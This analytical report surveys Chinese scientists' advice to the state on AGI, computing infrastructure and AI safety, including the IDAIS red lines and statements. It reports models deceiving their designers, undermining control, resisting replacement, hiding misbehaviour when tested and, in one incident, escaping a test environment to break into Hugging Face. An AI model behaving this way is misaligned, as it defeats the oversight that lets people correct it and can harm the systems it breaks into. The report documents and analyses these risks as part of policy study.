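Gao's reported talks in 2025 and 2026 are about computing power. On 10 April 2025, two weeks before Zheng's Politburo lecture, he spoke at a summit on national wealth. The news site Huanqiu, whose headline called him a Chinese Academy of Engineering academician, reported that he compared computing to electricity. Scattered power sources had eventually joined into a grid, and he expected computing to do the same. The China Computing Network would connect users in the east of the country with computing centres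 in the west.

Gao said the network was building 16,000P of capacity on Chinese chips, which is 16 quintillion calculations a second. The figure is hard to compare with foreign systems because Huanqiu didn't report the precision of the calculations, and chips can do many more calculations a second at low precision than at high precision.

He also predicted that the next wave of AI would be agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. He mentioned the Chinese agent Manus and a Google protocol that lets agents work together as signs that AI would make autonomous decisions in more fields. In the 2021 paper, the danger began with AGI's tendency to make autonomous decisions. Here Gao apparently presented AI's growing autonomy as a trend to prepare for, and Huanqiu reported no warning from him. That may reflect the audience, or what the reporter chose to include. Gao ended by saying that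 only those who embraced the AI era would be well placed in future competition.

He spoke about the network in Shanghai again in July 2026. China Daily's *Computing power highlighted as new-generation infrastructure in AI era* (2026) describes a forum on 18 July that Peng Cheng Laboratory helped organise. According to a news item on the share-trading platform Webull (2026), Gao said there that China would develop the network in three stages and had completed 70% of the first, which was to bring computing resources together. A single database, updated in real time, already covered 70% of the country's computing resources, and the National Data Administration had access to it.

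A database like this could help the state direct scarce chips to the projects it favours. It might also help a regulator notice an unusually large training run, which would be useful to anyone who feared an intelligence explosion. Neither report suggests that Gao proposed it for that purpose.

Gao does not compare China's chips or models with American ones in any of these reports. Tan Tieniu and Sun Ninghui gave legislators detailed figures on how far China was behind, while Gao's figures measure progress on China's own network. The clearest gap identified in work that carries his name is in safety research. His interest in Chinese chips suggests that he takes dependence on foreign suppliers seriously, but this is an inference from what he is building.

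### Far off, dangerous and worth building

Gao seems to believe that AGI is distant, very dangerous and still worth pursuing. These beliefs are compatible. If AGI is decades away, scientists have time to work on safety, and China needs computers for ordinary AI in the meantime. The 2021 paper also argues that improving narrow AI won't produce AGI. If so, a bigger computing network can serve factories and hospitals without bringing AGI much closer.

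That defence fails if today's language models and agents can develop into AGI. Gao would then be helping to build the infrastructure for an explosion that he has said would be catastrophic by default, and most of his remedies are still research topics. The rapid progress of language models since 2021 has made his defence harder to maintain. The reports of his 2025 and 2026 talks don't show whether he still holds that view.

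There is less evidence that Gao wants China to build AGI first. In the paper, he and his co-authors write about humanity as a whole and recommend sharing research between countries. A scientist who wants Chinese chips because American ones may become unavailable doesn't necessarily want a race to AGI. The project's title and Gao's position make it plausible that he wants China to lead, but he doesn't say so in the paper or in the reported talks.

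The view that the danger is distant also suits Gao as head of a state laboratory, because it justifies years of safety research without requiring limits on computing now. He may be entirely sincere, but his laboratory hasn't visibly given up anything so far because of his concern about AGI.

Gao comes across as fearing AI in Wasil and Durgin, and as wanting China to win in Huanqiu. Neither source misrepresents him, so sorting Chinese scientists into these two groups is less useful than asking what each adviser would have China give up for safety. Gao has asked for research, standards and trained people, all of which a Chinese laboratory could provide without training fewer models.

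## What have Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin warned of, and who heard them?

Yao and Zhang have called for measures that would burden China's AI industry far more than the research and standards Gao has asked for. In statements they signed through IDAIS, which they helped start, they have urged governments to register the largest training runs, send independent auditors into AI companies and delay the release of dangerous models.

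The organisers say the scientists presented two of the IDAIS statements to senior Chinese officials, but they don't name the officials. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024, and Xinhua's report of the letter doesn't mention AI risk.

### Yao's warnings

According to Sheehan, Yao began to raise AI safety in public talks around 2020, before ChatGPT made the subject popular. In 2023 he spoke about it more often and more urgently. That October he put his name to a paper with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and others. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* warned that unchecked AI progress "could culminate in a large-scale loss of life and the biosphere" and even in human extinction. It proposed technical research on safety and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on it.

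Nothing else with Yao's name on it is quite as bleak as this paper. But it has many authors, so it is weak evidence of how he would describe the danger himself. His own talks and interviews are better evidence.

At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2024, Yao called for what Sheehan describes as an urgent "rebalancing" of AI research towards safety. The word implies a smaller share for other AI research, which Gao's proposals don't require. But if the total budget grew fast enough, other research wouldn't have to lose funding.

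Yao gave his sharpest warning in June 2025, when he said, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He also called for attention to "existential risks". Both quotations come from the South China Morning Post, as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, so it had no reason to include anything Yao said in favour of building faster.

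Gao and his co-authors had also worried in 2021 about a system that could mislead its testers, but they were writing about a future conscious machine. Yao was talking about large models, which companies already sell.

In an interview a month later with Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet, Yao said he thought AGI was arriving faster than anticipated and that it lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin, 2025, *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). The second point draws on his own field, the theory of computation, for which he won the Turing Award. Researchers in that field can prove that an algorithm always gives the right answer or never needs more than a certain number of steps, but nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large model will behave.

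Yao was more guarded about loss of control. He said several experts had argued that AI might become smarter than people and hard to control, but he did not quite say that he agreed. He added that people everywhere could enjoy better lives if safety governance was done well. The headline's phrase "urgent global control" is stronger than anything the article attributes to him.

In the same interview, Yao also made a case for development. He expected AGI to have many commercial applications, which he said would make safety matter more. He also promoted Shanghai as a world centre for AI safety governance, saying it had the right timing, location and people. He may well be right about the city, but he has a stake in it as dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which had helped to host an IDAIS meeting there a few days earlier.

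In March 2026, Yao and other experts at Tsinghua's College of AI, where he is dean, discussed safety with a delegation from the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit organisation that runs IDAIS. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) records that he signed the latest IDAIS statement in London in April.

### Zhang, uranium and Chernobyl

Zhang was among the senior figures who spoke publicly about AI safety in the first half of 2023. That year he compared AI with nuclear technology. As Wasil and Durgin quote him in English, he said that "if humankind had a choice, perhaps it would be best not to discover" dangerous materials such as uranium and radium.

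Zhang's remark is startling from a former president of Baidu, but it isn't a call to stop. His wording suggests that he thinks people can't choose to stop AI, just as they have no such choice about uranium. He also began by saying that *every* technology is like nuclear technology, so the remark is less specific to AI than it looks in a list of quotations about extreme risk.

Zhang later signed two statements that draw other lessons from nuclear history. The March 2024 Beijing statement says that cooperation between scientists and governments helped prevent nuclear war, and calls for the same with AI. The April 2026 London statement argues that the Chernobyl accident still damages the nuclear industry, although modern reactors are vastly safer, and that an AI disaster could likewise destroy public trust and waste the technology's benefits.

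Of the three comparisons, the one to Chernobyl is probably the most likely to persuade China's leaders. They want AI in every industry, and the comparison presents caution as a way to protect that plan.

By signing IDAIS statements, Zhang has also endorsed the London forecast about cyberattacks and a proposal to spend a third of AI research and development budgets on safety.

His institute, Tsinghua AIR, exists to do research for industry, and its website shows both sides of his position. In May 2026 it posted the London statement, whose signatories say that capable AI agents compound the risks of misuse. The neighbouring news item has a headline about the "unlimited possibilities" of agentic AI. The two items are consistent, since agents can be both useful and dangerous, but a ministry official visiting the site could find support for either promoting agents or restraining them.

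### Five meetings

The first IDAIS meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, dates the meeting to 18–20 October 2023. The Safe AI Forum says it takes no money from companies that develop AI.

The table lists the requests in each statement. The Oxford entry comes from extracts in Wasil and Durgin, the Shanghai entry from the organisers' summary in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and the other three from the full texts.

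| Meeting | Main danger | Asked of developers | Asked of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Spend a third of AI research and development on safety; satisfy regulators that systems won't cross red lines | Fund independent safety research in the same proportion; be able to shut down a dangerous system and all its copies |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Systems that copy themselves, seek power, deceive people or help attackers | Spend a third on safety; demonstrate convincingly that red lines won't be crossed | Register the largest models and training runs; make access to world markets depend on adequate national rules |
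| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophe from loss of control or misuse, possibly at any time | Show that the most capable models are safe before releasing them; accept independent audits | Set up an international body; plan for emergencies; pay for research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Test and monitor models before and after release; design them to be safe from the start | Require these safety measures; agree on red lines that outsiders can verify |
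| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by criminals, terrorists or individuals | Check who is using the most dangerous models; give defenders early access; filter biological data out of training | Protect infrastructure; test frontier models; fix rules on testing and delayed release in a legal compact |

About twenty people signed at Oxford, including Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Beijing statement was the first signed by people from Chinese AI companies, including Zhang Peng, who runs the model developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Huang Tiejun, one of Gao's co-authors on the 2021 paper, also signed it.

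The Beijing signatories drew five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. None should unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. Finally, none should consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines. This last rule protects the others, because regulators can't enforce a ban on behavior that a system can hide.

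The meeting in Venice was about enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), an account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds. A model with modest abilities would need only limited testing. Once its abilities suggested that it was near a red line, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists the design was safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

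The Venice signatories also wanted governments to be able to check one another's claims. They suggested audits, software records and, eventually, mechanisms built into AI chips. Such chips would be awkward for China, whose leaders want hardware that no foreigner can control, unless Chinese engineers could inspect the mechanisms or build their own.

Signatories in Venice included Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, Sam Bowman of the American company Anthropic, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. The 2025 Carnegie study of China's AI safety network, by Singer and his co-authors, therefore partly assessed people who had signed a statement with Carnegie's own president.

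Yao and Hinton took part in the Shanghai meeting of 22–25 July 2025. According to its statement, some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Yao had made his remark about deceptive models a month earlier, so he was probably following the same research.

### From shutdown to delay

Within two years, AI systems seemed closer to crossing two of the Beijing red lines. In 2024 the scientists said that no system should consistently deceive its designers, and in 2025 they said that some systems already tended to undermine human control. In 2024 they also ruled out autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses, and by 2026 they were writing that some frontier systems could carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks. Neither later description quite matches its red line, since a system can deceive people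 without doing so consistently and can attack with a person directing it.

The penalties became milder over the same period. At Oxford the signatories wanted any system that crossed a red line to be terminated immediately. The London text, which never uses the words "red line", proposes thresholds for dangerous hacking abilities that would trigger testing and a delay in release, though not necessarily a permanent one. This is partly because London dealt with a different problem. A system that escapes its operators has to be switched off, whereas a model that criminals might use could be safe to release once software companies have repaired the flaws it can find.

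The spending demand also weakened. The Oxford and Beijing statements call for a third of research and development budgets. The Venice statement calls for "a significant fraction" of global spending to go into new research funds, and the London statement doesn't set a share.

Loss of control, which was central in Oxford and Beijing, appears once near the end of the London statement, as a longer-term danger. The organisers may have picked a narrower topic that year, and AI-enabled hacking had become much more pressing. Hacking is also easier for the Chinese and US governments to agree on. Both want to prevent terrorists from shutting down their power grids, and they can agree on that without accepting that their own companies might lose control of an AI system.

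### The London forecast

Under the London forecast, non-state actors with minimal capacity, including criminal groups and individuals, will gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" by about April 2027. Such capabilities let an attacker shut down hospitals, water supplies, financial markets or air traffic control, which once required a well-funded organisation.

The signatories base their forecast on what they say frontier models could already do. By their account, these systems complete coding work in hours that would take expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Someone with access to such a model no longer needs the experts. The signatories say this allows people with less expertise to cause harm and increases how much harm is possible.

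They expected biology to follow more slowly. In two years, they wrote, frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. By mid-2025 these systems could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. They therefore asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which would stop someone with a dangerous design from buying the parts.

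The cyber forecast has a date, which most warnings about AI lack, but it will still be hard to score. "Certain" capabilities could mean a few or many, and the signatories attach no probability. Attackers could also have the capabilities and fail to use them successfully, particularly when defenders have AI too. The signatories thought some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could keep it from affecting society as a whole. If April 2027 passes without a disaster, they could say either that governments acted in time or that attackers had the means and didn't use them. A fairer test would be whether investigators can show that a small group without specialists carried out an attack that once required a state's resources.

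The forecast is useful to China's leaders even if it proves a little early. It includes the threatened systems and a deadline, and security agencies already understand the work required, such as protecting the grid and replacing old software, so a minister could act on it without holding any view about AGI.

### What officials heard

The best-documented case of Yao and Zhang's group raising frontier AI risk with Chinese officials is the 2024 Beijing meeting. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, on the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. They also discussed existential risk, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

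In Shanghai the following year, the scientists again met senior officials and technology executives and presented the new statement on deception. The organisers' summary describes what the scientists said but not how the officials responded.

These meetings address frontier risk much more directly than anything in the Politburo readouts, but the organisers are the only source for what happened at them. The organisers want their dialogues to matter, and an official can easily express enthusiasm to a Turing Award winner in front of foreign guests. It would also matter which ministries the officials came from. Foreign ministry officials might use the red lines in negotiations with Washington, while someone from the science ministry could turn them into a research programme. "Senior" could mean a minister or the head of a department.

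The officials did at least hear an unusually blunt message. Unlike a Politburo lecturer, the IDAIS scientists brought a text they had negotiated among themselves, and half of them were foreigners whom the Party couldn't easily ask to tone it down.

Yao's exchange with Xi is better documented and much less relevant to risk. Tsinghua University dates Xi's reply to 11 June 2024, three months after the Beijing meeting. Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024) reports that Xi praised Yao's twenty years of teaching and research in China and his love for the nation. Xi hoped Yao would find new ways to train innovative people, combine disciplines and help China achieve "high-level self-reliance and strength in science and technology". The reported remarks don't mention AI or its dangers, though Xinhua gives Yao's title as dean of an AI college.

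Yao had written first. By Xinhua's account, he described his work in training talent and in scientific innovation, and expressed his determination to contribute to "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation". The account doesn't mention safety. Xinhua could have left that part out, but Yao's reported response to the reply was also about talent and innovation. In *President's reply seen as great honor for academic*, Zhao (2024) reported in China Daily that Yao said he felt "greatly inspired" and would do more to nurture top talent and promote interdisciplinary work.

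The only exchange between Xi and Yao on public record is about national strength, but it may still have helped Yao speak about the dangers of AI. The month after Xi publicly praised him, Yao spoke at China's most prominent AI conference and called for research to shift towards safety. Few people there were in a position to accuse him of disloyalty. The idea that Xi's praise protected Yao is a guess about how prestige works in the Chinese system, and nothing in the letter shows that Xi meant to protect him.

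### Foreign listeners and Chinese ones

Much of what the two men have put their names to, including the 2023 paper, was written in English with foreign colleagues. Both were senior advisers to the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which Bengio led and the British government commissioned. In February 2025 Yao gave a keynote speech in Paris at the launch of CnAISDA, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

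A sceptic could take this as a sign that the warnings serve a diplomatic purpose. Chinese officials have repeatedly worried that other countries would exclude China from international AI governance. Sheehan points out that by signing the declaration at Britain's 2023 summit, China kept its place in those discussions without taking on any new requirements. Famous scientists can serve the same purpose by signing statements alongside Bengio and Hinton, and those statements don't bind the government.

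An essay on the website of a Tsinghua University security research centre comes close to calling all such warnings strategic. Its writer argues that countries now compete over how AI risk is defined, and observes that the United States emphasises "existential risks" from "frontier models".

That observation also counts against the sceptic. The Beijing statement opens by warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity". If Yao and Zhang had wanted only to help Chinese diplomacy, they could have talked about unequal access to AI, a standard theme of Chinese officials. Instead, they used terms that some of their compatriots associate with American interests.

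Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues more broadly against reading such warnings as diplomacy. The blog's author studied three other scientists, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. Most of the statements cited were in Chinese, on local platforms. Many were speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad, which would be an oddly ineffective way to spread propaganda to foreigners. The author concedes that some experts probably talk about safety to join a global class of farsighted thinkers, and thinks this is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow.

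Yao meets that standard fairly well, since he had been raising the subject for about three years before IDAIS began. Zhang made his public comparison with uranium in 2023, when many others were starting to talk about AI risk, though he has signed statements repeatedly since then. Both are easier to accuse of speaking to please foreigners than the scientists in Logogram's study, because they made so many of their strongest claims at international meetings.

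Chinese audiences have heard some of these warnings directly. Yao spoke at the Shanghai conference and to Yicai, and IDAIS publishes its statements in Chinese and English. Zhang's institute posted the official Chinese translation of the London statement on 27 May 2026, more than five weeks after the meeting. The translation keeps the one-year forecast, the call for a legal compact and the mention of loss of control, so nobody seems to have softened it for the domestic audience.

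One sentence does differ. The English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese figure is lower for money but higher for lives, so this looks like a translator's slip rather than censorship.

Public records show that Yao and Zhang warned foreign peers and Chinese readers in some detail, but a statement on a university website is not equivalent to a briefing for the State Council. For Chinese officials, the records contain only the organisers' descriptions of two meetings, and no text that either man wrote for officials.

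### What a signature costs

The argument that Yao and Zhang are sincere depends partly on whether they risk anything by signing. Several of the demands they signed conflict with what the Chinese government wants. Under the Beijing statement, a country would lose access to world markets if international auditors found its AI rules inadequate. China could agree to let foreigners judge its laws this way, but that would be a large concession.

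The London signatories also wanted particular care with open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers can't recall. They asked for delayed release of models with dangerous abilities. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, the Chinese government had called for AI technologies to be available to the public "under open-source terms". The two positions are compatible, since the delays would apply only to the most capable systems, but Yao and Zhang were asking for limits on a practice their government had publicly supported.

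The political risk of signing was probably low, however, because senior officials would hardly have met the group in Beijing if the leadership had objected to its existence. The demands are also only requests. Zhang Peng signed a call for developers to spend a third of their budgets on safety, but when Sheehan wrote five months later, China's leading AI companies had published relatively little safety work. Five months is a short time, and companies can do safety work without publishing it, but the signature doesn't seem to have led to visible change.

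Some of the proposals would benefit the people who made them. Yao and Zhang both run research institutes, and a rule that sent a third of AI spending to safety would provide a great deal of money for research. But requirements to register training runs, submit safety cases or delay releases would burden companies like the one Zhang used to run and start-ups founded by Yao's former students. Their support for those requirements is better evidence of sincerity than the signatures alone.

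But the statements ask all the leading AI countries to accept these limits together, and the London text singles out the United States and China. None of the statements asks China to slow down first. In Venice the scientists asked states to treat safety as a field for cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". A Chinese leader could agree to that and still try to overtake the United States.

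## What do other leading scientists tell the state?

Other scientists have given the state nearly opposite advice. Zhu Songchun wants a national programme to build AGI, with the same status as the programme that developed China's nuclear weapons. Zeng Yi told readers of *People's Daily* that slowing down a little would be better than rushing into superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Neither man seems to be an academician. The academicians who discuss AI in public mostly talk about less dramatic subjects, such as mathematics, industry or software failures.

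### Zhu Songchun's "atomic bomb"

Zhu, a computer vision researcher, returned to China in 2020 and runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In March 2023, as a CPPCC member, he proposed raising AGI to the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era programme behind China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. According to a press report translated in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*, he compared AGI's influence to that of an atomic bomb in information technology. He said China would have the "ace in the hole" in international competition if it built a truly general system first. He expected AGI to disrupt warfare, industry, how the state governs society, and "cognitive confrontation", roughly the contest over what people believe.

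His evidence was mostly about American spending. Microsoft had put more than 3 billion dollars into OpenAI and planned to add 10 billion, and he said the United States had spent over 2 billion on university laboratories working on AGI. He feared that China's gap with the United States would widen, and asked the state to plan domestically controlled "clusters" of AGI research, companies and investment funds. The press report gives no budget, number of chips or deadline, though the proposal may have been more specific.

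This is close to what four scientists asked of Deng in 1986, and Zhu's comparison draws on the prestige of their generation. But the comparison is imperfect, because China's physicists already knew that a nuclear bomb worked when they began their programme, while nobody in 2023 had built an AGI. A crash programme could have spent a fortune on the wrong design, and Zhu himself thinks most of the field has the wrong one.

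He used competitive language again in March 2024, telling reporters that winning the race was "of paramount importance to our nation" and that talent was the key, according to the Global Times. *What CPPCC members say* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) quotes him calling AGI a "key battlefield" and, in the next sentence, hoping for its "safe development".

### His case against large language models

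In a January 2025 interview (Yuan, 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*), Zhu rejected the idea that AGI is simply big data, big computing power and large models. He said a general system must be able to do an unlimited range of tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and decide from its own values rather than passively from data. His slogan is "small data, big tasks". The approach is modelled on children, who learn a great deal from a few examples, and Zhu has designed a test for AGI based on how psychologists assess infants.

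He also made the political argument that the United States promotes the belief that other countries can't overcome its advantages in data, computing power and chips. As a result, he said, companies elsewhere lose confidence and invest cautiously, capital flows to America, and the technological gap really does widen. He thought China's "Battle of the Hundred Models" in 2023, when companies rushed out similar products, had wasted resources on imitation. That March, in unusually blunt remarks for a state adviser, he said that government agencies had a "severely inadequate understanding" of AI and warned of "chaotic investment", as Cai (2025) reported in the South China Morning Post.

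DeepSeek, which became famous within weeks of the January interview, supports only half of Zhu's case. It showed that a Chinese company could compete despite American advantages, but it did so with large language models. Those models have kept improving, so his bet against them now looks riskier.

But some people who build such models share his complaint about imitation. Yao Shunyu, a researcher at Tencent, told a Beijing summit in January 2026 that Chinese teams quickly master a method once someone has shown that it works, but that too few people take risks on new ones. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he names the machines that print chips and the software ecosystem as China's main bottlenecks. Zhu had presented chips partly as an obstacle that Americans exaggerate, so an official who heard only him might underestimate how much they matter.

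Zhu's institute is building the alternative, a system called "Tong Tong" that reached version 3.0 in March 2026 and practises in a simulated town with more than 2,000 kinds of objects. In a demonstration described in 世界新聞網's *中關村論壇閉幕「通通3.0」跨越式升級 發布21項重大科技成果* (2026), it had to find the owner of a lost pet. Without human intervention, it asked passers-by, changed its plan when things moved and ranked competing tasks partly by its own values. Gao Wen and his co-authors feared a general system that increasingly makes its own decisions, but Zhu is aiming for that independence. His answer to the danger is to give the system good values and test for them.

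In July 2026 he spoke at Shanghai's World AI Conference for the first time since 2019. Tencent Tech (2026) interpreted his long absence as a stance against the industry's faith in ever larger models, and its headline said he warned Chinese companies not to be led astray by "Musk faith". In the published text of his speech (2026), he begins by acknowledging that people fear AI agents will replace them. IT Home (2026) reported that he said on state television the same week that AGI is in essence "making people" and therefore needs scholars who study what a person is.

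His two arguments are in tension. In 2023 he treated American spending as a reason for alarm, but by 2025 he described the belief that such spending decides the race as partly an American narrative. Both times, he recommended national support for a distinctly Chinese route to AGI, which his own institute is pursuing.

### Money, mathematics and open models

Bai Chunli, a chemist and former president of the Academy of Sciences, made a more conventional case for state investment in May 2023. 环球网's *中科院原院长白春礼:2030年我国人工智能核心产业规模将超过1万亿元* (2023) reports his view that China's core AI technology was weak, its industrial ecosystem was incomplete, and it had far too few top specialists. He recommended the "new whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates people and money on a few key technologies but works within a market economy. He also cited a forecast that China's core AI industry would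 exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which was already the state's target in its 2017 plan.

In a March 2026 interview for a special issue on the annual political meetings, Chen Mufa, a mathematician in the Academy of Sciences, argued that AI is essentially algorithms and that algorithms need mathematics (陈 and 殷, 2026). Since 2021 his team has reworked an older Chinese theory of economic optimisation using Markov chains, which describe how a system moves at random from one state to the next. He thinks planners can use such tools, with accurate economic data, to work out how to balance an economy. He was recommending his own speciality, but the academy's conduct code gives members little room to recommend other fields.

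Pan Yunhe, who led the study behind the 2017 plan, has since written mainly about how machines should represent knowledge. In *On Visual Knowledge* (2019), he argued that AI needs knowledge about shapes, space and movement that is hard to express in words. A person can imagine turning a chair around before moving it, and Pan wanted machines to do something similar. This would help with design and manufacturing, which fits his older interest in practical uses of AI. Like his 2016 article, the paper is advice on making AI more capable, with little about loss of control.

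Wang Jian, an academician of the engineering academy, CPPCC member and founder of Alibaba's cloud business, sounds the least interested in rivalry. In China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026), he says that what matters is which country contributes more to the world through AI. He says China can contribute the most because its companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. By his reasoning, sharing code gives others the programmers' ideas, while sharing weights also gives them the benefit of all the electricity and computing power used in training.

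Wang changes what counts as winning in AI, but he still sees a contest and expects China to come first. He says China is "defining" how this stage of AI develops by opening its models. The interview leaves out the main objection to open weights, which is that developers can't recall them. The London statement raised that objection the next month. A policy that wins friends in poorer countries could also help criminals, and Wang gives officials no way to weigh the benefit against the risk.

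### Systems that already go wrong

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, an academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has worked on AI since 1978. He divides its history into three generations. The first gave computers explicit rules, which made them rigid. The second, which includes today's deep learning, lets computers learn from data, but the resulting systems are fragile and hard to explain or control. Zhang wants a third that combines knowledge with data so that people can understand and rely on it.

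He thinks loss of control has already begun, in a modest sense. Logogram quotes him saying in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only when their intelligence approached ours, but "we have already lost control while machines’ intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that nobody could reliably direct a neural network. His examples of harm were biased algorithms and fraud with forged video, and he then dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons. The London signatories of 2026, who had four more years of evidence, disagreed with him about weapons.

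Zhang separates deliberate misuse from accidents because they call for different remedies. Laws and public pressure can deter misuse, while accidents call for thorough testing, supervision at every stage and a plan for repairing the damage. But he doesn't think engineering can remove the problem completely. In his view, a machine needs some freedom and initiative to be intelligent, so it can't obey people in everything.

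He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops subjective consciousness. Officials could dismiss this warning, if they take it literally, as easily as the argument about conscious machines in Gao's 2021 paper. Logogram suggests that Zhang probably means something more practical: a system that has lasting goals, understands its own situation and plans ahead. If so, the warning is much more urgent, because engineers are trying to build all of these abilities into AI agents. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in persuading officials to take such failures seriously.

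Wu Jiangxing, an engineering academician who specialises in networks, assumes that every complex system contains flaws and perhaps back doors. In *Cyberspace Mimic Defense* (2020), he proposes running several differently built versions of the same component side by side. A controller compares their outputs and replaces any version whose output differs from the rest. An attacker who knows a flaw in one version would have to make most of the others produce the same wrong output at the same time.

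The design provides *anquan* in both senses. It protects against accidents, and it would also let China use foreign parts that it doesn't trust. Wu has promoted the same approach for AI, where it is likely to work less well. Different companies train their models on much of the same internet text, so several models may give the same wrong answer, and the controller would not detect the error.

### Zeng Yi asks for a slower pace

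Zeng's interview appeared in *People's Daily* on 9 January 2026 under the headline *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why is the world paying attention to superintelligence?"). It is often dated to February, when China Daily ran English excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026).

He said that researchers had found current mainstream models deceiving people to avoid being replaced, and hiding bad behaviour when they noticed they were being tested. He therefore expects worse from a superintelligence, which he thinks would become conscious and hard to understand. Its goals might differ only slightly from human values, but he argues that its abilities would magnify the difference into a catastrophe. He also thinks that models inevitably pick up bad behaviour from the record of human behaviour on the internet.

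The usual remedy is for companies to have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind people prefer. Zeng said this probably won't work on a superintelligence, though he didn't explain why. The usual argument is that people can't rate answers they don't understand. Zeng would prefer a system that develops its own moral intuition and empathy, and he wants an international body with real powers to coordinate AI governance.

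He then said it would be better to slow the pace slightly and make the safety foundations solid than to chase quick results that could lead humanity into an irreversible disaster. He didn't say how long the delay should last or what test would end it, and he didn't ask for a law. The recommendation was cautious, but the Party's main newspaper published it.

In the Chinese version, Zeng said that *developed* countries with advanced technology had a special duty to prevent reckless development. China officially considers itself a developing country, so a reader in Beijing would take him to mean mostly the United States. China Daily's English version has "countries with advanced AI technologies", which would include China. It also omits the findings on deceptive models, his most concrete evidence.

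By July he was speaking more starkly. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing, he said that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction "has always existed", because people haven't found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses (Guancha, 2026). He added that nobody can ever build a mathematically safe AI, and concluded that people should never let AI make their decisions. This doesn't follow from the premise alone, since people rely on doctors and aircraft that aren't perfectly safe either. His conclusion is more convincing for decisions that can't be reversed.

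Three weeks later Zeng told a forum in Beijing that his team had catalogued 176 types of bad human behaviour, and that large models had so far shown fewer than 30 of them. He took this to mean that many risks were still hidden. The count depends on how the team defined its categories, and some kinds of human misconduct may never apply to software. China News Service (2026) opened its report of the forum with an American accident then in the news, in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Zeng had been warning about such risks for years.

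### Two laboratory directors

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about machines that surpass people well before he co-wrote the 2021 paper with Gao. In 2015 he argued that nothing fundamental prevented the creation of a "superbrain" that could run without rest, cooperate on any scale and improve itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that it was unclear whether we would meet angels or devils. In 2024 he still thought that machines able to do everything people do were about twenty years away.

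In 2023 he signed the open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which asked developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. This is the clearest request for a pause by any of these scientists. Two years later he seemed to favour another approach, saying that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. That comparison is less reassuring if AI might act on its own. He has also called for spending as much effort on risk as on development, though he doubted that anyone would. Logogram notes that his own academy hasn't been a major producer of safety research.

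Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has backed his statements with more of his institution's work. Under his "AI-45° Law", capability and safety should advance together, along the diagonal of a graph that plots one against the other. He and his colleagues also sort safety methods into three levels. Methods at the lowest level make a model roughly well behaved, those at the next let people intervene in how it works, and those at the highest have the model reflect on its own values and the likely results of its actions.

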